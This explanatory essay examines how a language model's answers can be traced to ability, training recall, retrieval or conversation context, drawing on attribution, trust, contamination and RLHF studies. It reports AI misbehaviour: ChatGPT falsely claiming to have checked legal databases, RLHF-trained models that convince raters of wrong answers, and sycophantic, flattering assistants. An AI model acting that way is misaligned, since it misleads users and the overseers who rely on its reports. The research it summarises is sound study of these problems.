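# Attributing a language model's good answers to ability, training, retrieval or context

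## Four sources of a good answer, and what it means to attribute one

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Attribution means assigning a model's answer, or part of it, to the source that produced it. This is hard because a model can produce the same correct answer, word for word, in quite different ways.

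Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it replies "Austin". At least four routes lead to that reply:

- **Working it out.** The model gets from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The same procedure would serve for Miami or Seattle, which is what makes it an ability: the model can apply it correctly to new cases.
- **Recalling a training text.** The question and its answer stood side by side in some online quiz, and the model learned the pair. It need not have learned anything about how Dallas, Texas and Austin are related.
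- **Reading a retrieved page.** Software around the model ran a web search and pasted an article about Texas into the prompt, and the model took the capital from there.
- **Repeating the user.** Ten messages earlier the user mentioned a drive from Dallas down to the state capital, Austin.

There is evidence that at least one model can work out an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment on the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers located features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts. The model activated features for Dallas being in Texas, then connected these to a separate concept, Austin being the capital of Texas. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". A memorised pairing of question and answer would not have changed in this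 way, so the intermediate step of identifying the state contributed to the answer. It is harder to say whether a remembered link between Dallas and Austin also contributed. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

### The Air Canada bereavement fare

Who cares which route it was, if the answer is right? A case about a wrong answer makes the stakes easier to see.

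After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In the same reply, the words "bereavement fares" linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied well within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the claim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

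The chatbot in this case was probably not a language model, although people who write about language models often cite the case. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026), for example, opens with it to illustrate the consequences of a model's false statement. According to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an Air Canada spokesperson said that the airline had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available, and the tribunal never heard evidence about how it worked. *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, raises the possibility that it was a rule-based bot that matched keywords to prepared replies. If so, somebody may have left an old script in place.

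How the chatbot produced its wrong answer made no difference to Moffatt's compensation, because the Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, whether a static page or a chatbot supplied it. But the repair depends almost entirely on how the error arose. If the fault lay in a script, an employee could rewrite the script. If a language model had produced the same sentence, it might have recalled an old policy from its training text, and correcting the website would not fix the error unless the corrected page also reached the prompt. The model might instead have worked from another airline's page, which is a fault in the search. It might also have misread the right page, or repeated the claim of a customer who wrote "I think I have 90 days".

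The same goes for correct answers. If one airline chatbot takes the fare rules from the current policy page and another recalls them from training, their answers will look the same until the airline changes the rules. The first will then probably give the new rules, while the second will keep giving the old ones.

### Training, context and retrieval

A model's training has two broad phases. In pretraining, the network processes a very large body of text and learns to predict the next token. Each prediction error leads to small adjustments to its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The result is a base model, which is not yet a chatbot. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about reinforcement learning for language models, gives the example of a base model that, when asked about the capital of Italy, may continue with another quiz question because quiz questions tend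 to come in lists in its training text.

Post-training covers all the training after that. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good responses to instructions. According to a University of New Mexico teaching page, the mechanics are similar to those of pretraining, and the main difference is that the data are curated demonstrations instead of a broad web crawl. In preference training, the model learns to favour the answers that human or AI raters prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, and training makes successful behaviour more likely.

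Parametric knowledge is what a model can produce from its weights alone, with nothing relevant in the prompt. Brink and colleagues test for it by withholding a passage and using three prompt formats to ask the model for a name that the passage contains. They count the name as known if the model gives it in response to any of the three.

The other place an answer can come from is the context, which is everything in the prompt when the model writes: the operator's instructions, earlier messages, documents and the results of any tools. The context window is the limit on how much text a model can accept at once. The weights don't change during an ordinary chat, so when a chatbot appears to remember what the user wrote ten messages ago, it is because those messages are still in the context.

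Retrieval fills part of that context automatically. A program sends a query to a search engine or database and places the passages it finds in the prompt. The model receives both retrieved pages and the user's remarks as tokens, but it is useful to distinguish them because different people wrote them and a reader has different reasons to trust them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* that fetching a document is not the same as attributing the answer to it. The model may have had the page in its prompt and still answered from its weights.

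### Why the sources overlap

These four sources overlap, so an answer doesn't always belong to just one. Pretraining produces both ability and recall, and the training objective does not distinguish between them. A network can get better at predicting sums by storing sums or by learning to add. When Anthropic examined how Claude adds 36 and 59, it found that one path through the network estimated the total while another determined the last digit, and the two combined. This is neither a lookup in a stored table nor the method that children learn at school. Attributing this answer to training is therefore correct but explains very little.

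The sources of the Dallas answer are just as mixed. Even a model that works out the answer has to recall that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, and only the step of combining those facts is new. A model that copies "Austin" from an article uses a reading ability it acquired in training.

Post-training further complicates attribution because it changes whether and how a model expresses what it has already learned. Anthropic found a circuit in Claude that is active by default and leads the model to reply that it lacks the information. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates other features that suppress this circuit, and the model answers. When the researchers forced this suppression for "Michael Batkin", a name the model did not recognise, it claimed fairly consistently that he plays chess. A good answer about Michael Jordan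 therefore depends on two separate mechanisms in this case, one that recalls the facts and one that determines whether the model answers.

Whether post-training is the source of "Austin" depends on the comparison. It might well be the source if the alternative is a base model that responds to the question with five more questions. But post-training may have added nothing compared with the same base model given a prompt laid out as a list of questions with their answers, since that layout alone can be enough to produce the answer. Neither comparison is wrong, so an attribution claim needs to state which answer with the source it is comparing to which answer without it, with everything else held the same.

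### Corroborative and contributive attribution

The word "attribution" has a second ambiguity, which Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, set out to remove. Researchers who worked on citations used it for finding a text that supports an answer. Researchers who worked on training data used it for finding the text that led the model to give the answer. Worledge and colleagues put both into one framework. Take some part of an answer, $z$, and a candidate source, $s$. An evaluator $v(z,s)$ gives the pair a score, and the source counts as an attribution for that part of the answer if the score reaches a chosen threshold. The two meanings differ in what the evaluator measures. (Working with parts is sensible, since a single sentence may combine a remembered name with a figure from a web page.)

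In corroborative attribution, the score is 1 if the source supports the statement and 0 if it does not. Under the strictest definition of support, the source must contain the same words. A looser definition allows a valid paraphrase, and another requires only that the statement follow logically from the source. The same texts would support the same answer from a different model. An ordinary citation, including one that a model writes itself, is at most corroborative attribution.

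Contributive attribution scores how important a source was in causing a particular model's answer, by comparing that model with one trained on the same data minus the source. One version compares the loss, a number that rises as the model gives the answer less probability. Another compares the answers the two models write. Worledge and colleagues illustrate the second version with the diameter of the moon, which a model gives as 3,475 kilometres. Suppose we remove one training document and retrain the model. If the new model answers "at least 3,000 kilometres", the document contributed, because the original figure doesn't follow from the new answer. If it answers "3,475,000 metres", the answer means the same thing, so by this test the document did not contribute.

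Their formal definition covers only training sources, though in an appendix they suggest extending it to the prompt by asking what the model would have written without a given passage. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) built a method around that question in *ContextCite*. They also show how much attribution by corroboration can differ from attribution by contribution. If a model misreads a sentence in a document and writes something false, a search for corroboration may find nothing, since no text supports the false statement, but a search for contribution should lead to the sentence the model misread.

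Some tasks need both contributive and corroborative attribution. To establish that a model has memorised a text, Worledge and colleagues require that the output match the text exactly and that the text had a strong influence on the output, because a match alone could be a common phrase. They also give the example of a lawyer who uses a model to draft a rental contract. The lawyer wants to know whether the draft borrows from contracts written for another state or country, a contributive question, and whether it complies with local law, a corroborative one. The statute relevant to the second question need not have been in the training data.

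### Measuring the difference a source makes

The counterfactual definition becomes concrete with numbers. Say a model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.95 when the article about Texas is in the prompt, and 0.20 when someone deletes the article and leaves the rest alone. The article's contribution, on this contrast, is a rise of 0.75. Researchers often work with logarithms instead. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the drop in log-probability after removing the sources that a method ranks highest, which for this one article would be

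$$\log 0.95 - \log 0.20 \approx 1.56$$

in natural logarithms. Both figures describe the same change: with the article present the answer is 4.75 times as probable.

The 0.75 is the difference between the answer's probability with the article and its probability without it, and it depends on what else was present in both cases. If the user had already mentioned Austin, the probability without the article might have been 0.90, and the same article would have added only 0.05. The 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of the answer came from the article, and it doesn't measure whether the article is accurate.

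The "without" side of the comparison differs for each source. For a retrieved page or an earlier message, researchers delete the text and run the model again, which takes little compute. For a training document, the strict test requires training a second model without it, so researchers mostly estimate the effect. For post-training, the natural comparison is the base model. Ability is harder to test because there is no text to delete. Researchers can interfere with an intermediate step, as Anthropic did with Texas, or ask the model new questions that it cannot have seen paired with their answers.

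Even for a single document, its effect on an answer depends on what "without the document" means. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four models simple factual questions, each with a one-sentence document and an instruction to follow the document if it was relevant. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" when the document says the capital is Paris, "Paris" when the document is about melting snow, and "Tokyo" when the document says the capital is Tokyo. The true document therefore changes the answer when compared with a false document, but not when compared with an irrelevant one.

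When the model is given the true document and answers "Paris", the answer is overdetermined, meaning that two or more sources could each have produced it alone. Removing either source may then change almost nothing. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) explain in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that a passage that fully supports the answer can therefore receive a score near zero.

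## Why readers cannot tell the source from the answer

A researcher can test whether an article about Texas produced the answer "Austin" by deleting the article and running the model again. Most readers have only the answer, so they rely on the signs people use to judge one another: fluency, detail and apparent confidence.

In people, these signs are some evidence of knowledge. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, explains why using Harry Collins and Robert Evans's distinction between two kinds of expertise. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk like a specialist, and contributory expertise is closer to knowing the subject itself. Some people learn the talk without the knowledge, but someone who learns to talk like a physicist usually learns some physics too. A reader therefore has some reason to believe an account that sounds like a physicist's.

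Language models break this correlation because they learn to produce likely text, and a sentence in an expert's style can be likely whether or not the model has the relevant fact. Claude's claim that the unknown Michael Batkin plays chess has the same form as "Michael Jordan played basketball", and the wording doesn't show that the first is invented and the second recalled.

Magnus recounts that in 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing court opinions and quotations that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real. It replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not access.

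### Magnus's five methods

Magnus goes through five methods people use to decide whether to believe something they read online, and argues that each fails with a chatbot. One is judging by style, which fails for the reason just given.

Readers can also rely on authority, believing an established source and doubting a disreputable one. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be an authority because it models only discourse, not the world the discourse is about.

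Readers can also ask whether a claim is plausible, which still works for rejecting nonsense. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a little-known idea in the philosophy of science, it once replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Readers can spot this mistake without knowing any philosophy, because two of the names don't match. But a claim that sounds plausible may be a guess, and readers can't tell this from a chatbot's tone, as they often can when a person is guessing.

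Calibration means testing a source on what you already know and then trusting it a little further. This makes sense with a human expert, whose knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where yours does. ChatGPT often answered well about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic. When it was then asked about a related thesis, it wrote several paragraphs that were often terrible. When it was asked about the thesis at the start of a conversation, it replied that it had no information. The good answers that would have earned a reader's trust were therefore part of the context that led to the bad one.

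The last method is to consult several sources and believe what they agree on. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, adds little. He also questions why a reader who is going to consult traditional sources as well would consult the chatbot at all.

The argument about authority is overstated, because the idea that a chatbot represents only discourse is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Texas experiment, in which changing the state represented inside Claude changed the capital it named. Magnus anticipates such evidence and replies that any such model of a subject sits inside a model of all discourse, where unrelated text can distort it. The argument about style holds either way, because a worked-out answer and a memorised one can read exactly the same.

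### Track records and checking

An obvious reply to Magnus is that we could judge a chatbot without relying on its prose, as we do a thermometer, by checking its answers against the truth and counting how often they are right.

Informal track records mislead people. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its response to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 judgments across 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody changed their mind. When people did, they generalised as they might about another person. Those who saw a correct answer to an economics calculation became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong.

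Vafa and colleagues then scored how well such beliefs fitted eight real models, using a small language model to predict what people would believe. For each question the score is

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, $b$ is the person's belief that it will, and $\alpha$ is the weight on errors. A person with weight $\alpha$ should rely on the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. When mistakes cost no more than missed opportunities ($\alpha=1$), GPT-4 had the best average score of the eight, 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a user who demands 99% confidence ($\alpha=99$) it had the worst, 0.379.

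The paper concludes that larger models can induce false confidence, but the best model at that threshold, the much smaller Alpaca, scored only 0.392. With 500 sampled question pairs, a difference this small could be noise. The level of the scores is more informative than the difference between them. At $\alpha=99$ the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the wrong answers, so 0.379 means that they would have given those answers about a 62% chance of being right. That figure is above 60% for all eight models.

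A formal track record should do better. An airline could ask its chatbot a thousand fare questions, compare the replies with the policy page, and repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model. This answers Magnus's objection that chatbots keep changing, at least for one narrow task. But how far the results apply beyond the test depends on where the answers come from, and a perfect score doesn't show whether the chatbot will still be right after the airline changes its rules.

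Checking individual answers also works, even when the reader doesn't know their source. A search of a legal database would have exposed the invented cases. The chatbot is still useful when its answers need checking, because confirming a citation is often much quicker than finding one. But checking provides only corroborative attribution, which doesn't show whether the next answer will be good.

### The reader's confidence and the model's

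*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examines how well people judge a model's answers when they can't check them. It compares people's confidence in the answers with the model's own, measured from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, which users don't normally see. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants saw each question with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

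The researchers used the area under the curve, or AUC, to measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the participants' confidence scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models had useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations conveyed little of it.

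In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and wording of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were less confident when the wording expressed doubt. To simulate a model that says "I am not sure" when its confidence is low, the researchers then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these ratings, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

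These are older models, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so people may not overestimate current chatbots by the same amount. There is also a limit to how much better wording can help. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average AUC of 0.79 for one measure of model confidence across 30 combinations of model and task. In its example, a model that withholds doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% must also discard more than half of its correct ones. Even then, readers couldn't use confidence to identify an answer's source, because a model can be equally sure of something it recalled and something it copied from the prompt.

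### What explanations add

Chatbots now often show some account of their reasoning, which might help readers judge an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation but would struggle to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Each of the five groups had 25 people and saw different material alongside the question.

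| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. The table supports this only for the one-sided argument, which increased acceptance of wrong answers by about four judgments in a hundred. The full trace, the text the model generates before answering, helped people accept right answers but barely changed how often they accepted wrong ones. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest in the group with no explanation,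 at 47.3%, and lowest in the group that saw arguments for and against, at 40.9%. The latter group also accepted the fewest wrong answers, though still nearly half of them.

The format that helped people most depended on how familiar they were with the problem. Among people who said they knew the answer immediately, those who saw only the model's answer judged 80% of cases correctly, against 61.5% for those who saw arguments on both sides. Among people who thought they could solve the problem given time, those who saw only the answer judged 47.4% correctly, against 64.0% for those who saw both arguments. People who could not solve it did best with the full trace (58.9%), slightly ahead of both arguments (56.7%). Each group made only about 200 judgments in all, so these subdivisions are small. Still, it makes sense that an argument against a right answer does most harm to someone who already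 knew it was right.

The study also asked participants whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the reasoning traces. But DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided arguments after a different model, DeepSeek R1, had already answered, so the explanations people most often found helpful had played no part in producing the answers. Whether the reasoning traces report what led to the answers is a separate question.

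Explanations can sway people even on matters of common sense. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 everyday questions, such as where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, each with its accepted answer and a wrong one. GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against each answer, and people rated the answers' plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers compared these 3,000 ratings with ratings from an earlier study whose participants saw no arguments.

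A supporting argument raised the ratings of wrong answers by nearly half a point on average. It also lowered the ratings of right answers, by 0.26 points on one set of questions and 0.44 on the other. Palta and colleagues suggest that people take an argument for something obvious as a hint that it is less certain than they thought. Opposing arguments lowered the ratings of right answers by more than a point. When people saw both arguments, the gap between right and wrong answers shrank from about 1.8 points to 1.0 on one set and from 1.9 to 1.5 on the other. This fits the exam study's result for people who already knew the answer. Arguments on both sides may help readers who have little else to go on, but they can weaken a judgment that was already sound.

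### Style without ability

A model can also learn in training the qualities that impress readers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of them as equal or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem-solving, the fine-tuned models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. In one example, a fine-tuned model explained a machine-learning method in ChatGPT's layout, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but almost all of the content was wrong.

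This result is about 2023 models and broad imitation. Imitation can improve accuracy when the examples are close to the task. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers that resembled one factual test, its score on that test approached ChatGPT's. Style carried over from a general collection of chats, and it was enough to win over raters who lacked the time or expertise to check the answers.

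### How preference training can widen the gap

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common form of preference training. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The developer wants correct answers, but the ratings record which answers people approve of. If raters sometimes mistake confidence for correctness, the reward model learns the same mistake, and the language model can get higher scores by sounding confident. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalise admitted uncertainty, so that training favours confident assertion, but it does not measure this. There is better evidence that raters favour agreement. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Sharma and colleagues,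 who found that answers matching a user's stated view often get higher ratings, and that training for those ratings can make answers less truthful.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. The researchers trained one model to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program. RLHF barely improved correctness, but people accepted more of the wrong answers. For the story questions, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the reward model had learned from judgments of that task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when it had learned from general chatbot preferences. For wrong programs, the share rose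 from 29.6% to 47.9%.

The experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. In some 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences, using a newer model and the full stories, and accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. Wen's side replied that limited information was part of the design, since hurried human raters lack it too.

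Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. People did accept more of the wrong answers from the original models, so the original experiment still shows that a model with no way to answer correctly can learn to be more convincing. It is poor evidence that ordinary preference training has this effect when the model can find the correct answer and the reward model has some way to recognise it.

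Research since then has mostly studied persuasion as a deliberate aim. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that post-training for persuasiveness raised one model's effect on people's attitudes from about 6 to 9 percentage points, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o. Using a reward model to select among candidate replies worked better than fine-tuning on examples. By contrast, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) found that fine-tuning on persuasive examples increased attitude change by a modest 0.30 standard deviations, and that preference training on top of that added nothing. A persuasive manner can therefore also come from the examples a model imitates, so it may be wrong to blame preference training in particular.

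The review by Wu and colleagues includes two further experiments that are closer to ordinary use. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they endorsed users' false beliefs more often, while their scores on standard benchmarks held up. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. In their experiments with 2,405 participants, validating advice left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet participants rated the validating assistants as more trustworthy.

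A developer who trains on ratings like these will reward the validation. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

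## Telling recall from ability

To find out whether a model recalled an answer or worked it out, researchers can search its training data, change the question, or use a question written after the developers collected that data. All three methods work because recall, unlike ability, requires the training data to have contained something close to the answer.

### Searching the training data

The most direct test is to look for the answer's wording in the training data. Few developers publish that data, but the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all of it. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training examples. The tool takes about four and a half seconds to find which parts of an answer of about 450 tokens appear word for word in the training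 data, along with documents that contain them.

Scanning trillions of tokens for every phrase would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses an index called a suffix array. A suffix is everything from one position in a text to its end. The program sorts all the suffixes of the training data in advance, much as a dictionary sorts words.

Suppose the training data contains "the capital of Texas is Austin" and the model writes "the capital of Texas is large". To find the longest match that starts at "capital", the program looks up where "capital of Texas is large" would go in the sorted list of suffixes. The suffix with the longest matching opening must be just before or just after that place. Here it is "capital of Texas is Austin", so the match is "capital of Texas is". This takes one lookup, and doubling the training data adds only about one step to it.

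The whole process has five steps:

1. Do this lookup from every position in the answer, and discard any match that lies inside a longer one. A match may not run past the end of a sentence or begin partway through a word.
2. Keep the most distinctive matches. The program multiplies together the frequencies of a match's tokens in the training data. A low product means that the match is long or contains rare words. The program keeps one match for every 20 tokens of the answer.
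3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each match.
4. Merge overlapping matches, and merge excerpts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine formula. It favours documents that share words with the question and answer, especially words that few of the other documents contain.

The ranking measures only whether a document is on the same topic. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the relevance of the top document from 0 to 3, and the average rating was 1.82.

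A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. In one of the paper's examples, an OLMo model correctly solves a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. One line of the solution calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, and OLMoTrace finds that line word for word in the post-training data. But anyone who knows the formula would write much the same line, so we'd expect a match whether the model recalled the line or did the calculation. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer, or even as support for it. Influence functions, by contrast, are meant to estimate a document's causal effect.

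The lack of a match doesn't prove that the answer is original either, because a model can reproduce a text in other words. Computer code makes this easy to test, since renaming the variables in a program doesn't change what it does. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) cut fragments from a collection of 100,000 code snippets, replaced some of the repeated words with random strings, and checked whether search tools could still find the original snippet.

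They scored each tool by mean reciprocal rank. A tool gets 1 for ranking the true source first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and its score is the average, shown here as a percentage. Their own hybrid tool first collects 100 snippets that a neural network represents as similar, then compares them using many short, overlapping sequences of characters.

| Fragment length in tokens | OLMoTrace | Hybrid tool |
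|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| 30 | 39.2 | 68.9 |
| 60 | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 480 | 67.3 | 99.3 |

Each renamed word splits an exact match in two, often leaving short phrases that many programs share. A seven-token fragment seldom contains a renamed word, so OLMoTrace does better on fragments of that length. The hybrid tool may have had a slightly easier test, because its scores seem to come from a mix in which only half the fragments went through the renaming procedure. But when Gurioli and colleagues raised the chance of renaming each eligible word from 10% to 60%, the hybrid tool's average score fell by only four points, so an easier test can't explain a 45-point gap. All the fragments came from known snippets rather than a model's output, so the experiment shows how well the tools find a source that exists but can't show whether a model has copied anything.

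### When the training data contains the test

Missed copies matter most for benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions researchers use to compare models. If the questions get into the training data, a problem called contamination, a high score may partly reflect recall. Developers try to filter them out, mostly by looking for matching strings of words.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for what such filters miss. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data of Olmo 3, a newer model from the Allen Institute, for semantic duplicates. These are training examples that pose the same task as a test question in different words, or that supply the idea needed to solve it. The team found duplicates for at least 76% of the problems in a set from CodeForces, a programming competition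 site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. No single filtering method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

"Contamination" may be too strong a word for some of these cases. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the researchers found another such function in the training data. This is a textbook exercise, so it would be unusual for a model trained on code not to have seen it.

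Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on those questions and on the other half, which had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data. Training on merely similar texts had almost no effect. When semantic duplicates made up 4 in every 10,000 training examples, roughly the rate the researchers estimated for real training data, accuracy on the other half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

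Recall of particular answers can't explain the gain on questions that had no duplicates. But the improvement mostly didn't carry over to related benchmarks, so Spiesberger and colleagues call it shallow generalisation. The evidence for this is weak for MuSR, because the related benchmark was so hard that Olmo 3 was scoring near chance. The model seems to have learned a procedure that works for one type of question.

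Recall and ability are therefore not always clearly separate. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar point with GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. A model that has seen three such problems may have to reason its way through the fourth, but after 10,000 it may solve the next one by completing a familiar pattern, even if it has never seen that particular question.

When the training data is secret, researchers have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses CoDeC, a method by Zawalski and colleagues that measures the model's confidence on a benchmark question, then measures it again with other examples added to the prompt. The extra examples usually raise confidence on unfamiliar questions but tend to lower it on memorised ones, apparently because they disrupt recall. The benchmark's contamination score is the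 share of questions on which confidence falls. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities, and it gives evidence about the benchmark as a whole, so a fall in confidence on one question doesn't show that the model memorised that question.

### Altering a known question

Another approach is to edit the question instead of the training data. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains what to expect from two kinds of edit. If a small edit changes the meaning, a model that relies on recall will tend to give the old answer, which is now wrong. If the edit changes only the wording, a model that reasons should still answer correctly, while one that depends on the familiar text may fail.

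In a simple problem, Maria buys 6 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 15 pencils. How many does she have left? The answer is 6 × 12 − 15 = 57. We can alter the names, the numbers or the rules.

| What changes | Altered problem | Right answer | Recalled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Tomasz buys 6 boxes of 12 bolts and gives away 15 | 57 | 57 |
| Numbers | Maria buys 7 boxes of 11 pencils and gives away 15 | 62 | 57 |
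| Rules | Maria buys 6 boxes of 12, throws out 2 broken pencils from each box, then gives away 15 | 45 | 57 |

If the model still answers 57, the answer to the original problem, after the numbers change, that is strong evidence of recall, because nothing in the new problem leads to 57. A different wrong answer, such as 63, is more likely an arithmetic slip. Both lower the score equally, so wrong answers are worth reading as well as counting. A correct answer when only the names change is little evidence either way, since recall and calculation both give 57.

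Now suppose a model gets 90 of 100 original problems right and 80 of 100 altered ones. It would be a mistake to conclude that it had memorised ten answers. The altered problems may simply be harder, perhaps because the numbers are less convenient or the wording is awkward. To check, we need a comparison model that hasn't seen the originals. If that model falls from 84 to 78, the alteration seems to cost about six points without any help from memory, which leaves

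$$(90-80)-(84-78)=4$$

points that memory might explain. With only 100 problems in each set, four points could easily be chance.

This figure leaves out overdetermined answers, which the model had memorised but could have worked out anyway, so it also isn't a count of all the memorised answers.

A suitable comparison model rarely exists, so *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) makes its own. It fine-tunes three open base models on ordinary instructions and some GSM8K training problems. It then continues training a copy of each on data that includes 660 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, and holds back the other 659. It also rewords every test problem while keeping its numbers and answer. The paper can then compare leaked problems with unleaked ones, and measure how rewording affects models with and without the leak. The models without the leak may still have seen GSM8K in pretraining, though,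 since its problems have been online since 2021.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) applied the altered-question test by changing the rules of familiar tasks, for example by having GPT-4 add in base 9 instead of base 10, and accuracy fell sharply. GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) replaced fixed GSM8K problems with many variants that had different names and numbers, and models often did worse on them. Newer models have long since surpassed the ones tested in these papers.

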